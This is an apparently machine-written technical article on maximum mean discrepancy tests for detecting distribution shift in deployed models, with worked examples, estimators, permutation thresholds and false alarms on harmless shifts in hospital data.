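# Maximum mean discrepancy tests for distribution shift and their false alarms on harmless shifts

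## What a two-sample test decides, and what counts as a harmless shift

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test takes two samples and decides whether they come from the same probability distribution. It compares them using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. Developers use such tests to monitor machine learning models. They compare the data on which they built a model with the data it now receives, and treat a significant difference as a warning. But data change constantly, and many of these changes don't make the model perform any worse.

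Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts whether an inpatient will die within two weeks, and they ran an MMD test to detect when new patients differed from earlier ones. Suppose such a model was built on patients from academic hospitals and is now used on patients from a community clinic. The earlier patients form the reference sample, drawn from a distribution P, and the clinic's patients form the deployment sample, drawn from a distribution Q. P and Q are both unknown. The deployment sample contains inputs (age, laboratory results, source of admission) but no labels, because the new patients' outcomes are not yet known. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat shift detection in this way, as a two-sample test on unlabelled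 inputs.

### The test and its errors

A null hypothesis is a claim that a test rejects only when the data give enough evidence against it. In a two-sample test, the strict null is that the two distributions are exactly equal, P = Q. The analyst computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the two samples become more different. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null is true. Analysts commonly obtain it by randomly reassigning the points to the two samples many times and recomputing the statistic each time. They reject the null when the p-value is no greater than the significance level α, which is often 0.05.

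A small p-value does not mean a large difference. With enough patients, a trivial change in average age will produce a tiny one.

The type-I error is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and the user sets an upper limit on it, α. A hospital that tests a fresh batch every week at α = 0.05 should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, and it depends on how Q differs from P and on the number of points. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, raised the share of male patients in samples of chest X-rays and applied an MMD test. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 at a 40% increase. A failure to reject therefore does not show that P and Q are equal,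 and it is very weak evidence of equality when samples are small.

### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes while the distribution of the label Y given X stays the same, as when patients become older but the risk at each age stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of each value of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. In concept shift, or concept drift, the distribution of Y given X changes, as when a new treatment saves patients whose laboratory results used to predict death.

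Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes the prevalence of a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

A test on unlabelled inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic such a test computes is a function of X alone, so if the distribution of X has not changed, the distribution of the statistic has not changed either, whatever has happened to Y. The chance of an alarm is therefore the same as it would be with no shift at all.

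Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, produced the effect deliberately by changing the relation between inputs and labels in ten datasets, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. The argument applies to every label-free method, including their detector, which is not an MMD test. They scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of shifted from unshifted batches. On nine of the ten datasets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had also slightly disturbed the inputs, and the detector picked up that disturbance.

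Label shift, a change in class proportions, is easier to detect the more the classes' inputs differ. In the same experiments, the detector scored at least 0.92 on seven datasets after a label shift, but it missed the shift on two others, Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the classes' inputs overlap heavily.

### When a shift is harmless

None of these categories settles whether a shift does damage. For that one has to fix a model, a measure of performance and a margin. Let M be the measure, with higher values better, and let τ be the largest loss that the user accepts. A shift from P to Q is harmless, or benign, if

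M(P) − M(Q) ≤ τ.

Dolin and colleagues use this inequality as the null hypothesis of a separate test, in addition to testing the strict null. Podkopaev and Ramdas state the same condition in terms of expected loss and count a shift that improves the model's performance as benign too.

Their example shows how much depends on each choice. Two classes of points lie in the plane, each a round normal cloud of unit variance, with class 0 centred at (−2, 0) and class 1 at (2, 0). When the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%, the average of the first coordinate moves from 0.8 to −0.8. Even a plain comparison of means, on 100 points from each distribution, would detect that almost every time. A classifier that predicts class 1 whenever the first coordinate is positive errs on 2.3% of each class, so its accuracy is 97.7% at any mix of the classes. The shift is therefore harmless when judged by accuracy,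 even at a margin of zero.

Whether the shift is harmless depends on the model. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original mix puts its boundary at −0.21 instead of 0, because class 1 was more common. Its error rises from 2.1% to 3.0% when the proportions reverse, which is harmless if the margin is one percentage point but harmful if it is half a point. The answer also depends on the metric. The first classifier's accuracy does not change, but its precision, the share of class-1 predictions that are right, falls from 99.0% to 94.8%.

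For accuracy there is an exact expression, which Nguyen and colleagues derive. Let p and q be the densities of inputs and labels together before and after the shift, with p positive wherever q is, and let r = q/p. Let ℓ equal 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then

loss of accuracy = E_P[(r − 1) ℓ],

where E_P is the average over the original distribution. Wherever the model is right, ℓ is zero and the term vanishes. Only the probability that moves onto or off the model's mistakes counts, and a shift can rearrange everything else without costing any accuracy. Two models with different mistakes can therefore fare quite differently under the same change in the data.

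The hospital data support this. Models that Subasri and colleagues trained on academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained on community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones, even though both transfers involved the same two groups of hospitals. For younger patients, whether the move from community to academic hospitals looks harmful depends on the metric. AUROC, here the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, rose by 0.07. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of predicted deaths were real at different thresholds, fell by 0.26. This second measure also depends on how common deaths are, so part of the fall may come from the patients rather than from worse ranking. Averages can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of hospital sites, the aggregate scores of their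 X-ray classifier moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more sensitive.

Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on the margin, meaning how large a drop in accuracy is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift benign if accuracy fell by no more than about 4.8 points. They took this figure from a bound on sampling error with 1,280 test points, so it reflects what they could measure reliably rather than how much loss a user could accept. With a margin of three points, three of their seven benign datasets would have counted as harmful. Dolin and colleagues would set the threshold by what is clinically meaningful, which seems the better principle. Under it, two hospitals with the same model and the same patients may rightly disagree about whether a shift is harmless.

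### Correct rejections that are false alarms

The strict null and the performance condition are different claims. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same, the model's performance cannot change. A shift is harmless if the distribution changes but the model works as well as before. Rejecting the strict null is then correct, but it is a false alarm for a user who wanted to hear only about a failing model. The table lists the cases, with P and Q as the distributions of the inputs.

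| What has happened | Rejection as a verdict on P = Q | Rejection as a warning to the user |
|---|---|---|
| P = Q, and labels relate to inputs as before | Type-I error | False alarm |
| P and Q differ, performance is within the margin | Correct | False alarm |
| P and Q differ, performance has fallen beyond the margin | Correct | Wanted alarm |
| P = Q, but a concept shift has ruined performance | Type-I error | Wanted alarm, raised by chance |

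Setting the significance level to α = 0.05 limits the type-I error, the rate of rejection when P = Q, to 5%. It does not limit the false-alarm rate on harmless shifts, which is how often the test rejects when the shift is real but harmless. For any particular harmless shift, that rate is the test's power against it, so a test with more power against that shift raises more false alarms.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by altering the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores. Every output stayed the same to within rounding error, but an MMD test on the representations rejected in all six trials. The test was well calibrated, since on unshifted data the same kind of test rejected in one or two windows out of 30.

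Papers do not always distinguish the two rates. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) want a monitor that, when the inputs have changed, raises an alarm if the model underperforms and stays silent if it still performs well. They use "false positive rate" both for alarms when the distributions are equal and for alarms on harmless shifts. α sets the first rate directly, but their guarantee for the second needs further assumptions about the shift, so a low rate when the distributions are equal does not imply a low rate on harmless shifts.

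Whether an alarm on a harmless shift is unwanted also depends on the user. During the first wave of COVID-19, an MMD test flagged a change in the chest X-rays that Kore and colleagues monitored, while the classifier's AUROC stayed roughly level. They consider such a detection useful because it can prompt a hospital to re-evaluate its model when outcomes arrive late or labels are expensive. This is a fair argument for occasional alarms, but it weakens as they become more frequent, because each re-evaluation needs the labels the hospital was trying to avoid collecting. A benign null shift is a harmless shift that the user wants counted as "no change", such as a routine change in the mix of clinics. To avoid alarms on such shifts, the user needs a different null hypothesis, either one about performance or, as *USAD* (2026) proposes, a tolerance null that allows a stated distance ε between P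 and Q.

Unwanted alarms have three causes. First, P and Q may differ in a real but harmless way, and a sound test will reject more often as the samples grow. Second, the samples may not be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the observations changes their joint distribution. This can push the type-I error above α even if every patient comes from the same population, for example when one batch contains many records of a few people. Third, faulty calibration may set the wrong threshold for the statistic or the sample size. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the population stability index, a common drift score, gave false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches held fewer than 200 points.

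## The maximum mean discrepancy and how it is estimated

An MMD test needs one number that measures how far apart two samples are. The difference between their means is the simplest choice, but it misses differences that leave the means equal. For example, if patients at two clinics have the same average potassium level x, but the level varies more at one clinic, then the average of x² differs between the clinics even though the average of x does not. MMD compares the averages of a very large set of functions at once, and the kernel determines which functions are in the set. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the definition and estimators that later papers generally use.

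### From a kernel to a distance

The kernel k(x, y) must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any points x_1, …, x_n and any real weights a_1, …, a_n,

Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0.

Every such kernel has a feature map φ, which turns each data point into a vector in a Hilbert space H. H has lengths and inner products, and may have infinitely many dimensions. The kernel of two points is the inner product of their vectors, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls.

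The vectors in H are functions, and φ(x) is the function whose value at t is k(x, t). For a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) is a bell-shaped bump centred at x, and H consists of weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of those sums. The value of any function f in H at a point x is its inner product with φ(x), so f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these vectors:

μ_P = E_P[φ(X)], or, written as a function, μ_P(t) = E_P[k(X, t)].

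The value of the mean embedding μ_P at a point t is the average similarity between t and a random point from P. Because inner products are linear, μ_P also gives the average of every function f in H, since E_P[f(X)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩. It exists whenever the average of √k(X, X) is finite, which is always true for a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian. The mean embedding is different from the embeddings that a neural network computes, although an analyst can apply a kernel to those.

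Each distribution is now a single point in H, and MMD is the distance between two such points:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

Nobody has to compute φ to find this distance. Squaring it and multiplying out the inner product leaves only averages of the kernel,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The squared MMD is large when points resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble points from the other one. With a Gaussian kernel it lies between 0 and 2.

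### The largest difference in means

The name comes from an equivalent definition:

MMD(P, Q) = sup { E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(Y)] : f in H, ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }.

The supremum (sup) is the largest value that the difference in averages can reach over the unit ball of H, the set of functions in H with norm at most 1. The two definitions agree because the difference in averages equals the inner product ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Over the unit ball, this inner product is largest when f has norm 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is then the norm of μ_P − μ_Q.

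Without the limit on the norm, any nonzero difference could be made arbitrarily large by scaling up f. Limiting only the absolute value of f would not be enough. The bounded continuous functions can distinguish any two distributions, but if two finite samples share no values, some continuous function equals 1 on every point of one sample and −1 on every point of the other. The estimated discrepancy would then take its maximum value even if P = Q. Gretton and colleagues say that the set of functions has to be rich enough to separate different distributions and restrictive enough for the estimate to converge quickly. With a Gaussian kernel, a function that swings sharply between nearby points has a large norm, so the unit ball contains only smooth functions.

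The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to scale, it is

f*(t) = E_P[k(X, t)] − E_Q[k(Y, t)],

which is positive where points from P are more common nearby and negative where points from Q are. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. An analyst who receives an alarm can use the witness function to find the patients who contribute most to it. But the function depends only on the inputs, so it gives no indication of whether the model predicts badly for those patients.

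### When MMD is zero only for equal distributions

Some kernels can give an MMD of zero for distributions that differ. The linear kernel, k(x, y) = xᵀy, has a feature map that leaves each point unchanged, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean and MMD is the distance between the two means. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026) point out in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* that the test then becomes a comparison of means. The linear-kernel MMD is 1.6 in the earlier example of two round classes whose proportions reverse, but zero for the two clinics with equal average potassium.

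A richer kernel extends the comparison. On the real line, the quadratic kernel (1 + xy)² gives

MMD² = 2(E[X] − E[Y])² + (E[X²] − E[Y²])².

This detects the difference in variance between the clinics. It still cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, such as the normal and Laplace pair above.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q in H, so with a characteristic kernel it is zero exactly when P = Q, which is the strict null. The Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are characteristic on ordinary numerical data.

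For kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, derive a condition that is easy to check. Let ψ_P(ω) = E_P[exp(iωᵀX)] be the characteristic function of P, which describes the distribution by its frequencies ω and determines it completely. Then, for a bounded continuous kernel,

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |ψ_P(ω) − ψ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

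where Λ is a set of non-negative weights given by the Fourier transform of the kernel. The kernel is characteristic exactly when the support of Λ covers every frequency. If the weights vanished over a whole band of frequencies, two distributions that differed only within that band would have an MMD of zero.

The weights of a Gaussian kernel are positive at every frequency but fall off very fast at high frequencies. A characteristic kernel therefore guarantees that the MMD of two different distributions is above zero, but not that it is large enough to detect. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the kernel, that different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. For example, suppose a laboratory value has a standard normal distribution and a new machine rounds it to the nearest tenth. The original distribution P is continuous and the rounded distribution Q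 is discrete, so formally they are very different. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, however, their MMD is only about 0.0002, and a test would need tens of millions of values to detect it.

This kind of rounding would probably not harm a model, and its MMD is tiny. The two agree only by coincidence, because the definition of the MMD involves neither the model nor the labels. Reversing the class proportions is also harmless but produces a large MMD. The value also depends on the kernel, since changing the bandwidth changes the weights on the frequencies.

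### Energy distance

Some monitoring tools use the energy distance instead, which statisticians developed separately. For distributions with finite means it is

D_E(P, Q) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

The formula resembles that of squared MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that the energy distance is exactly twice a squared MMD. The kernel is

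k(x, y) = ½(‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖),

where z is any fixed point. The terms ‖x − z‖ and ‖y − z‖ each involve only one data point, so they add as much to the within-distribution averages as the cross term takes away. Only the distances between data points remain, and the choice of z makes no difference.

An energy-distance test is thus an MMD test with a particular kernel, and switching to it doesn't avoid alarms on harmless shifts, because the energy distance is positive whenever P and Q differ. Squaring the three distances in the kernel would remove this property, because it would produce the linear kernel (with z at the origin) and the test would compare only means.

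### Two estimators

In practice P and Q are unknown, and the analyst has samples x_1, …, x_m from P and y_1, …, y_n from Q. The simplest estimator replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

This is the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples, so it can never be negative. But it is biased upwards. The within-sample sums include each point's similarity to itself, which for a Gaussian kernel is always 1, whereas the definition calls for two independent draws. The unbiased estimator leaves those terms out:

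MMD²_u = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − (2/mn) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

Statisticians call estimators of the first form V-statistics and those of the second form U-statistics.

The unbiased estimate can be negative, even though it estimates a squared distance. When P = Q, the true value is zero, so the estimate must sometimes fall below zero unless it is always exactly zero. A negative estimate means that points in these samples happen to resemble the other sample more, on average, than their own. It does not by itself indicate an error in the code.

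The choice between the estimators rarely matters much. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses an unbiased estimator for samples of equal size and notes that the biased one would behave very similarly. Yang and colleagues choose the biased estimator because their test, which checks whether two distributions are close enough to pool, needs a statistic that is never negative. Using the same estimator for the statistic and its threshold does matter, because the two estimators can give very different values in small samples.

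### An example with eight points

Let X = {0, 1, 2, 3} and Y = {4, 5, 6, 7}, and take the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so we just need to count how often each distance occurs.

| Distance | Kernel value | Pairs within X | Pairs within Y | Pairs across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60653 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
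| 2 | 0.13534 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.01111 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00034 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 or more | below 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The mean similarity within X is

(3 × 0.60653 + 2 × 0.13534 + 0.01111) / 6 = 2.10138 / 6 = 0.35023,

and it is the same within Y. The mean similarity across the samples is

(0.60653 + 2 × 0.13534 + 3 × 0.01111 + 4 × 0.00034) / 16 = 0.9119 / 16 = 0.05699.

The unbiased estimate is therefore

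MMD²_u = 0.35023 + 0.35023 − 2 × 0.05699 = 0.586.

For the biased estimate, each within-sample average also includes four self-similarities of 1. It becomes (4 + 2 × 2.10138)/16 = 0.51267, and

MMD²_b = 2 × 0.51267 − 2 × 0.05699 = 0.911.

With four points in each sample, the self-similarities add 0.325 to the estimate. This amount shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows.

The witness function gives the same answer. Before scaling, its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.438, 0.584, 0.550 and 0.250, which average 0.456. Its values on Y are the same numbers in reverse order with a minus sign, so the two averages differ by 0.911. The function's norm is √0.911 = 0.955. Dividing by the norm scales the function into the unit ball, and the difference in averages becomes 0.911/0.955 = 0.955, which is the biased estimate of MMD itself.

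If the same eight numbers are instead assigned alternately, X = {0, 2, 4, 6} and Y = {1, 3, 5, 7}, and every point's nearest neighbours are in the other sample. The mean similarity falls to 0.068 within the samples and rises to 0.269 across them, so the unbiased estimate is −0.402. The biased estimate is still positive, at 0.064. Computing a p-value also requires the distribution of the statistic when P = Q.

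### Cost

Both estimators compare every point with every other, so computing time grows with the square of the total sample size. Two samples of 4,000 chest X-rays each contain about 32 million pairs.

For samples of equal size m, Gretton and colleagues offer an alternative that takes linear time. It groups the data into consecutive blocks of two points from each sample, computes

h = k(x_1, x_2) + k(y_1, y_2) − k(x_1, y_2) − k(x_2, y_1)

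for the first block and likewise for the others, and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, needs only about 8,000 kernel values for the X-rays, and can run on a data stream without storing past points.

The linear-time estimate is much noisier than the full unbiased one because it leaves out most pairs. In the eight-point example, taking the points in increasing order gives 1.202, while taking them in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, 6, 5, 7 gives 0.135. Averaged over all possible orders, the linear-time estimate would equal the full unbiased one, 0.586, but a single run uses only one order.

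The variance formulas in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* imply that, when P = Q, the standard deviation of the linear-time estimate is √(m − 1) times that of the quadratic-time estimate for paired samples, or about 63 times for m = 4,000. The linear-time estimate would need roughly 16 million points per sample to match the quadratic-time estimate's precision at that size. It therefore suits a service that receives data faster than it can compare them. A hospital with a few hundred new patients a week has little reason to use it, since the quadratic-time calculation takes little compute for so few patients and makes better use of scarce data.

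As a compromise, *B-tests* (2013) proposes splitting the samples into larger blocks, computing the full unbiased estimate within each block and averaging the results. With B points per sample in each block, the computation time is proportional to mB instead of m². Even moderate block sizes can give much more power than the linear-time test.

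## How the rejection threshold is set

An estimate of 0.586 for the eight points means little until we know how large the estimate tends to be when P = Q. The threshold should be a value that the estimate exceeds with probability at most α under the strict null. For a difference in means, an analyst can take this value from a table of the normal distribution, but no such table exists for MMD because the distribution of the estimate under the null depends on P, which is unknown.

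### The null distribution of MMD

Take two samples of n points each from the same distribution P. Subtract the mean embedding from every feature vector, and choose coordinates in H that are uncorrelated with one another. Let λ_l be the variance of coordinate l. In that coordinate, the difference between the two sample means is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 2λ_l/n. The biased estimate of squared MMD is the sum of the squares of these differences. A squared standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose mean is 1, and the unbiased estimator removes that mean. So as n grows, the distribution of

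n · MMD²_u approaches that of 2 Σ_l λ_l (χ²_l − 1),

where the χ²_l are independent chi-square variables. The weights λ_l are the eigenvalues of the centred kernel ⟨φ(x) − μ_P, φ(y) − μ_P⟩. They depend on both the kernel and P, and there are usually infinitely many of them.

The estimate is multiplied by n here, not by √n as in the ordinary central limit theorem. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) explain why in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*. The estimate averages the same four-term expressions h as the linear-time estimate. When P = Q, the estimate is degenerate, meaning that the average of h is zero even after fixing one point from each sample, so the term that normally produces a bell curve vanishes.

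The shape of the null distribution changes with the weights. With a linear kernel and standard normal data in d dimensions, there are d weights, all equal to 1. The 5% threshold is then 2.01 standard deviations above zero in one dimension and 1.72 in a hundred dimensions, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. In simulations, Shekhar and colleagues divided the MMD estimate by its standard deviation and found that the null distribution of the result still changed strongly between 10 and 500 dimensions, between equal sample sizes and sizes in a ratio of one to ten, and between a Gaussian and a quadratic kernel.

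### Approximating the limit

The spectral method estimates the weights from the data. The analyst computes the kernel matrix of the pooled points, centres it and finds its eigenvalues. The analyst then repeatedly puts these eigenvalues into the formula above with random chi-square variables to simulate the null distribution, and uses its 95th percentile as the threshold. According to Shekhar and colleagues, the simulated distribution converges to the correct one if the square roots of the true eigenvalues have a finite sum and the kernel stays fixed as the samples grow. Using only the largest few eigenvalues saves time, but this guarantee no longer applies.

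The gamma approximation takes less computation. It estimates the mean and variance of the null distribution and takes the threshold from the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. But a weighted sum of chi-square variables is not in general a gamma variable, and the fitted gamma is never more skewed than the true limiting distribution, so it can put too little probability far out in the right tail. If one weight is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01, the gamma threshold gives a type-I error of about 5.3% when α is 5%, which hardly matters, but about 1.7% when α is 1%. An older variant, which matches four moments with a curve from the Pearson family, also doesn't guarantee the type-I error rate.

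Small samples add two further errors, because the limit describes large n and the analyst has to estimate its weights or moments from the same few points. The true type-I error may be above or below α, and the output doesn't show which. Concentration inequalities avoid this problem because they bound the estimate at any sample size without knowledge of P. But the bounds have to hold in the worst case, so the type-I error is usually far below α and the test loses power.

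### The permutation test

The permutation test needs no formula for the null distribution. It works as follows.

1. Compute the MMD estimate T_0 from the two samples.
2. Pool the m + n points and shuffle them. Treat the first m as one sample and the remaining n as the other, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh shuffles until there are B permuted values T_1, …, T_B.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of permuted values at least as large as T_0) / (B + 1).
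5. Reject P = Q if p ≤ α.

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proves that the type-I error of this test is at most α for any sample sizes and any number of permutations. The proof needs only that the pooled points are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. This holds if P = Q and all the points are independent.

Under the null, an extra shuffle of the pool before the test begins would not change the distribution of anything computed afterwards. But it would make the original split a random split, just like the B others. So T_0 is one of B + 1 values produced in the same way, and each is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

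Of the B + 1 values, including T_0 itself, p(B + 1) are at least as large as T_0. The test therefore rejects only if this count is at most c, where c is α(B + 1) rounded down.

At most c of the B + 1 values can have a count of c or less. The smallest such value has at most c values at least as large as it, counting itself, and these include every other value with a count of c or less. Since T_0 is as likely as any other value to have such a count, the probability of rejecting is at most c/(B + 1), which is at most α.

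This argument does not depend on the sample size, the kernel's eigenvalues or the shape of P. If α(B + 1) is a whole number and no two values are equal, the type-I error is exactly α. Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action with Applications to Functional Data*, describe the spectral and gamma methods as the usual alternatives and choose permutations because of this guarantee.

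The permutation argument requires the strict null, P = Q. If the null allows some difference between P and Q, shuffling changes the joint distribution, and the same can happen if the records are not independent. The kernel also must not depend on which points belong to which sample. A bandwidth set from the pooled data meets this condition because shuffling leaves the pool unchanged.

### The smallest possible p-value

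The eight points 0, 1, …, 7 can be divided into two labelled samples of four in 70 ways, few enough to compute the estimate for each. The unbiased estimates average zero over the 70 divisions. The largest, 0.586, occurs only for the observed division, with {0, 1, 2, 3} as the first sample, and its mirror image, with {4, 5, 6, 7} first. The next largest is 0.367. The p-value is therefore 2/70 ≈ 0.029, and a 5% test rejects. The full list already includes the observed division, so the p-value calculation doesn't need to add 1. For the alternating samples {0, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}, whose estimate was −0.402, all 70 divisions give an estimate at least that large, so the p-value is 1.

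There are 70 ways to divide eight distinct points into two samples of four, and swapping the two samples leaves the estimate unchanged, so the p-value cannot be below 2/70, or 0.029. With three points per sample there are only 20 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A 5% test that uses every division can then never reject, however far apart the samples are. Five points per sample allow a p-value as low as 2/252, or 0.008. Samples of unequal size cannot be swapped in this way, so comparing three new patients with five earlier ones could give a p-value as low as 1/56, or 0.018.

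With larger samples the number of divisions is enormous, and the smallest possible p-value depends on B instead. The formula in step 4 can't give a value below 1/(B + 1), so a 5% test needs at least 19 permutations to reject at all, a 1% test needs 99, and a 0.1% test needs 999.

A small B also makes the result depend partly on which permutations are drawn. Suppose that 4% of all possible divisions give an estimate at least as large as the observed one. With 100 random permutations, a 5% test will reject in about 63% of runs on the same data. With 999, it will reject in about 93%. The type-I error is controlled in both cases, but two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions. Schrab and colleagues' power guarantees require many more permutations than validity does. For α = 0.05 and 80% power, their sufficient condition is about 4,500 permutations, though this figure comes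 from the proof technique and tests often do well with fewer.

### The defaults of a drift-detection library

Alibi Detect is an open-source library from the company Seldon that many developers use for monitoring. Its reference page, *alibi_detect.cd.mmd*, gives defaults of 100 permutations and a p-value threshold of 0.05. DataEval, another library with an MMD drift detector, also defaults to 100 permutations.

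Alibi Detect calculates the p-value slightly differently from step 4. Its PyTorch and KeOps versions use the proportion of permuted values that are at least as large as the observed one, without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. The reported p-value can therefore be zero, which a valid permutation p-value never is.

With the default settings, this does no harm. Seldon flags drift only when the p-value is strictly below the threshold, which with 100 permutations means that at most four of the permuted statistics reach the observed value. Under the null, the probability of this is 5/101, or 4.95%.

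Suppose a hospital monitors many wards and lowers the threshold to 0.001 to keep false alarms rare, but leaves the number of permutations at 100. The detector then flags drift whenever none of the 100 permuted values reaches the observed one. Under the null this has a probability of 1/101, so the type-I error is about 1%, ten times the chosen rate. With the formula in step 4, the p-value could not fall below 0.0099, so the detector would stay within the chosen error rate but could never flag drift. Using at least 999 permutations fixes either problem.

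The KeOps version also returns a distance threshold, described in the code as the squared MMD above which the detector flags drift. At the default settings, this threshold is the sixth-largest permuted value, but the detector flags drift only if the observed value exceeds the fifth-largest. In about 1 in 100 unshifted batches, the observed value will fall between the two, and the user will see a distance above the threshold but no drift flag.

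Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* explains that, by default, the detector sets the kernel bandwidth from the reference data alone, which saves time when a new batch arrives. Because the bandwidth then depends on which points are in the reference sample, the proof above does not strictly apply. With hundreds of reference points, replacing some with new points from the same distribution would barely change the typical distance between points, so the effect on the type-I error is probably small.

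### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap replaces shuffling with random signs. It requires samples of equal size, arranged in pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). For each two pairs, let

h_ij = [k(y_i, y_j) − k(y_i, x_j)] + [k(x_i, x_j) − k(x_i, y_j)].

The average of h_ij over all i ≠ j is an unbiased estimate of squared MMD. It differs from the earlier estimator only in leaving out the similarities k(x_i, y_i) within pairs, which gives it slightly more variance. To simulate the null, the analyst draws a sign ε_i for each pair, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes

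(1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} ε_i ε_j h_ij.

Repeating this B times gives the values for the p-value formula.

Setting ε_i = −1 has the same effect as swapping x_i and y_i between the samples, because the swap reverses the sign of every h_ij that involves pair i. Schrab and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap is equivalent to a permutation test that uses only such swaps. Under the strict null, these swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the earlier proof applies and the type-I error is again at most α at any sample size.

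Allowing only swaps reduces the number of rearrangements from (2n)!/(n!)² to 2ⁿ, which matters in very small samples. In the eight-point example, with 0 paired with 4, 1 with 5 and so on, the estimate is 0.549, the largest of the 16 possible values. Reversing all the signs gives the same value, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125 and the test cannot reject at the 5% level, although the full permutation test rejected for the same samples. The wild bootstrap needs at least six pairs before a 5% test can reject.

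In larger samples, the choice between permutations and the wild bootstrap makes little difference to power. Schrab and colleagues compared the two on simulated data and images of handwritten digits, with 500 or 2,000 points per sample, and found that power differed by at most about two percentage points, with neither method consistently ahead. They recommend the wild bootstrap for samples of equal size because their implementation of it runs slightly faster. The wild bootstrap needs equal sample sizes, so a monitor that compares a small weekly batch with a large reference set has to use permutations unless it discards most of the reference data.

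### Cross-MMD

Permutation takes time because the analyst has to compute the statistic on the original data and again after every shuffle, which makes 201 computations for 200 permutations. Shekhar and colleagues designed the cross-MMD so that its null distribution is approximately standard normal, so the analyst can compute the statistic once and take the threshold from the normal distribution.

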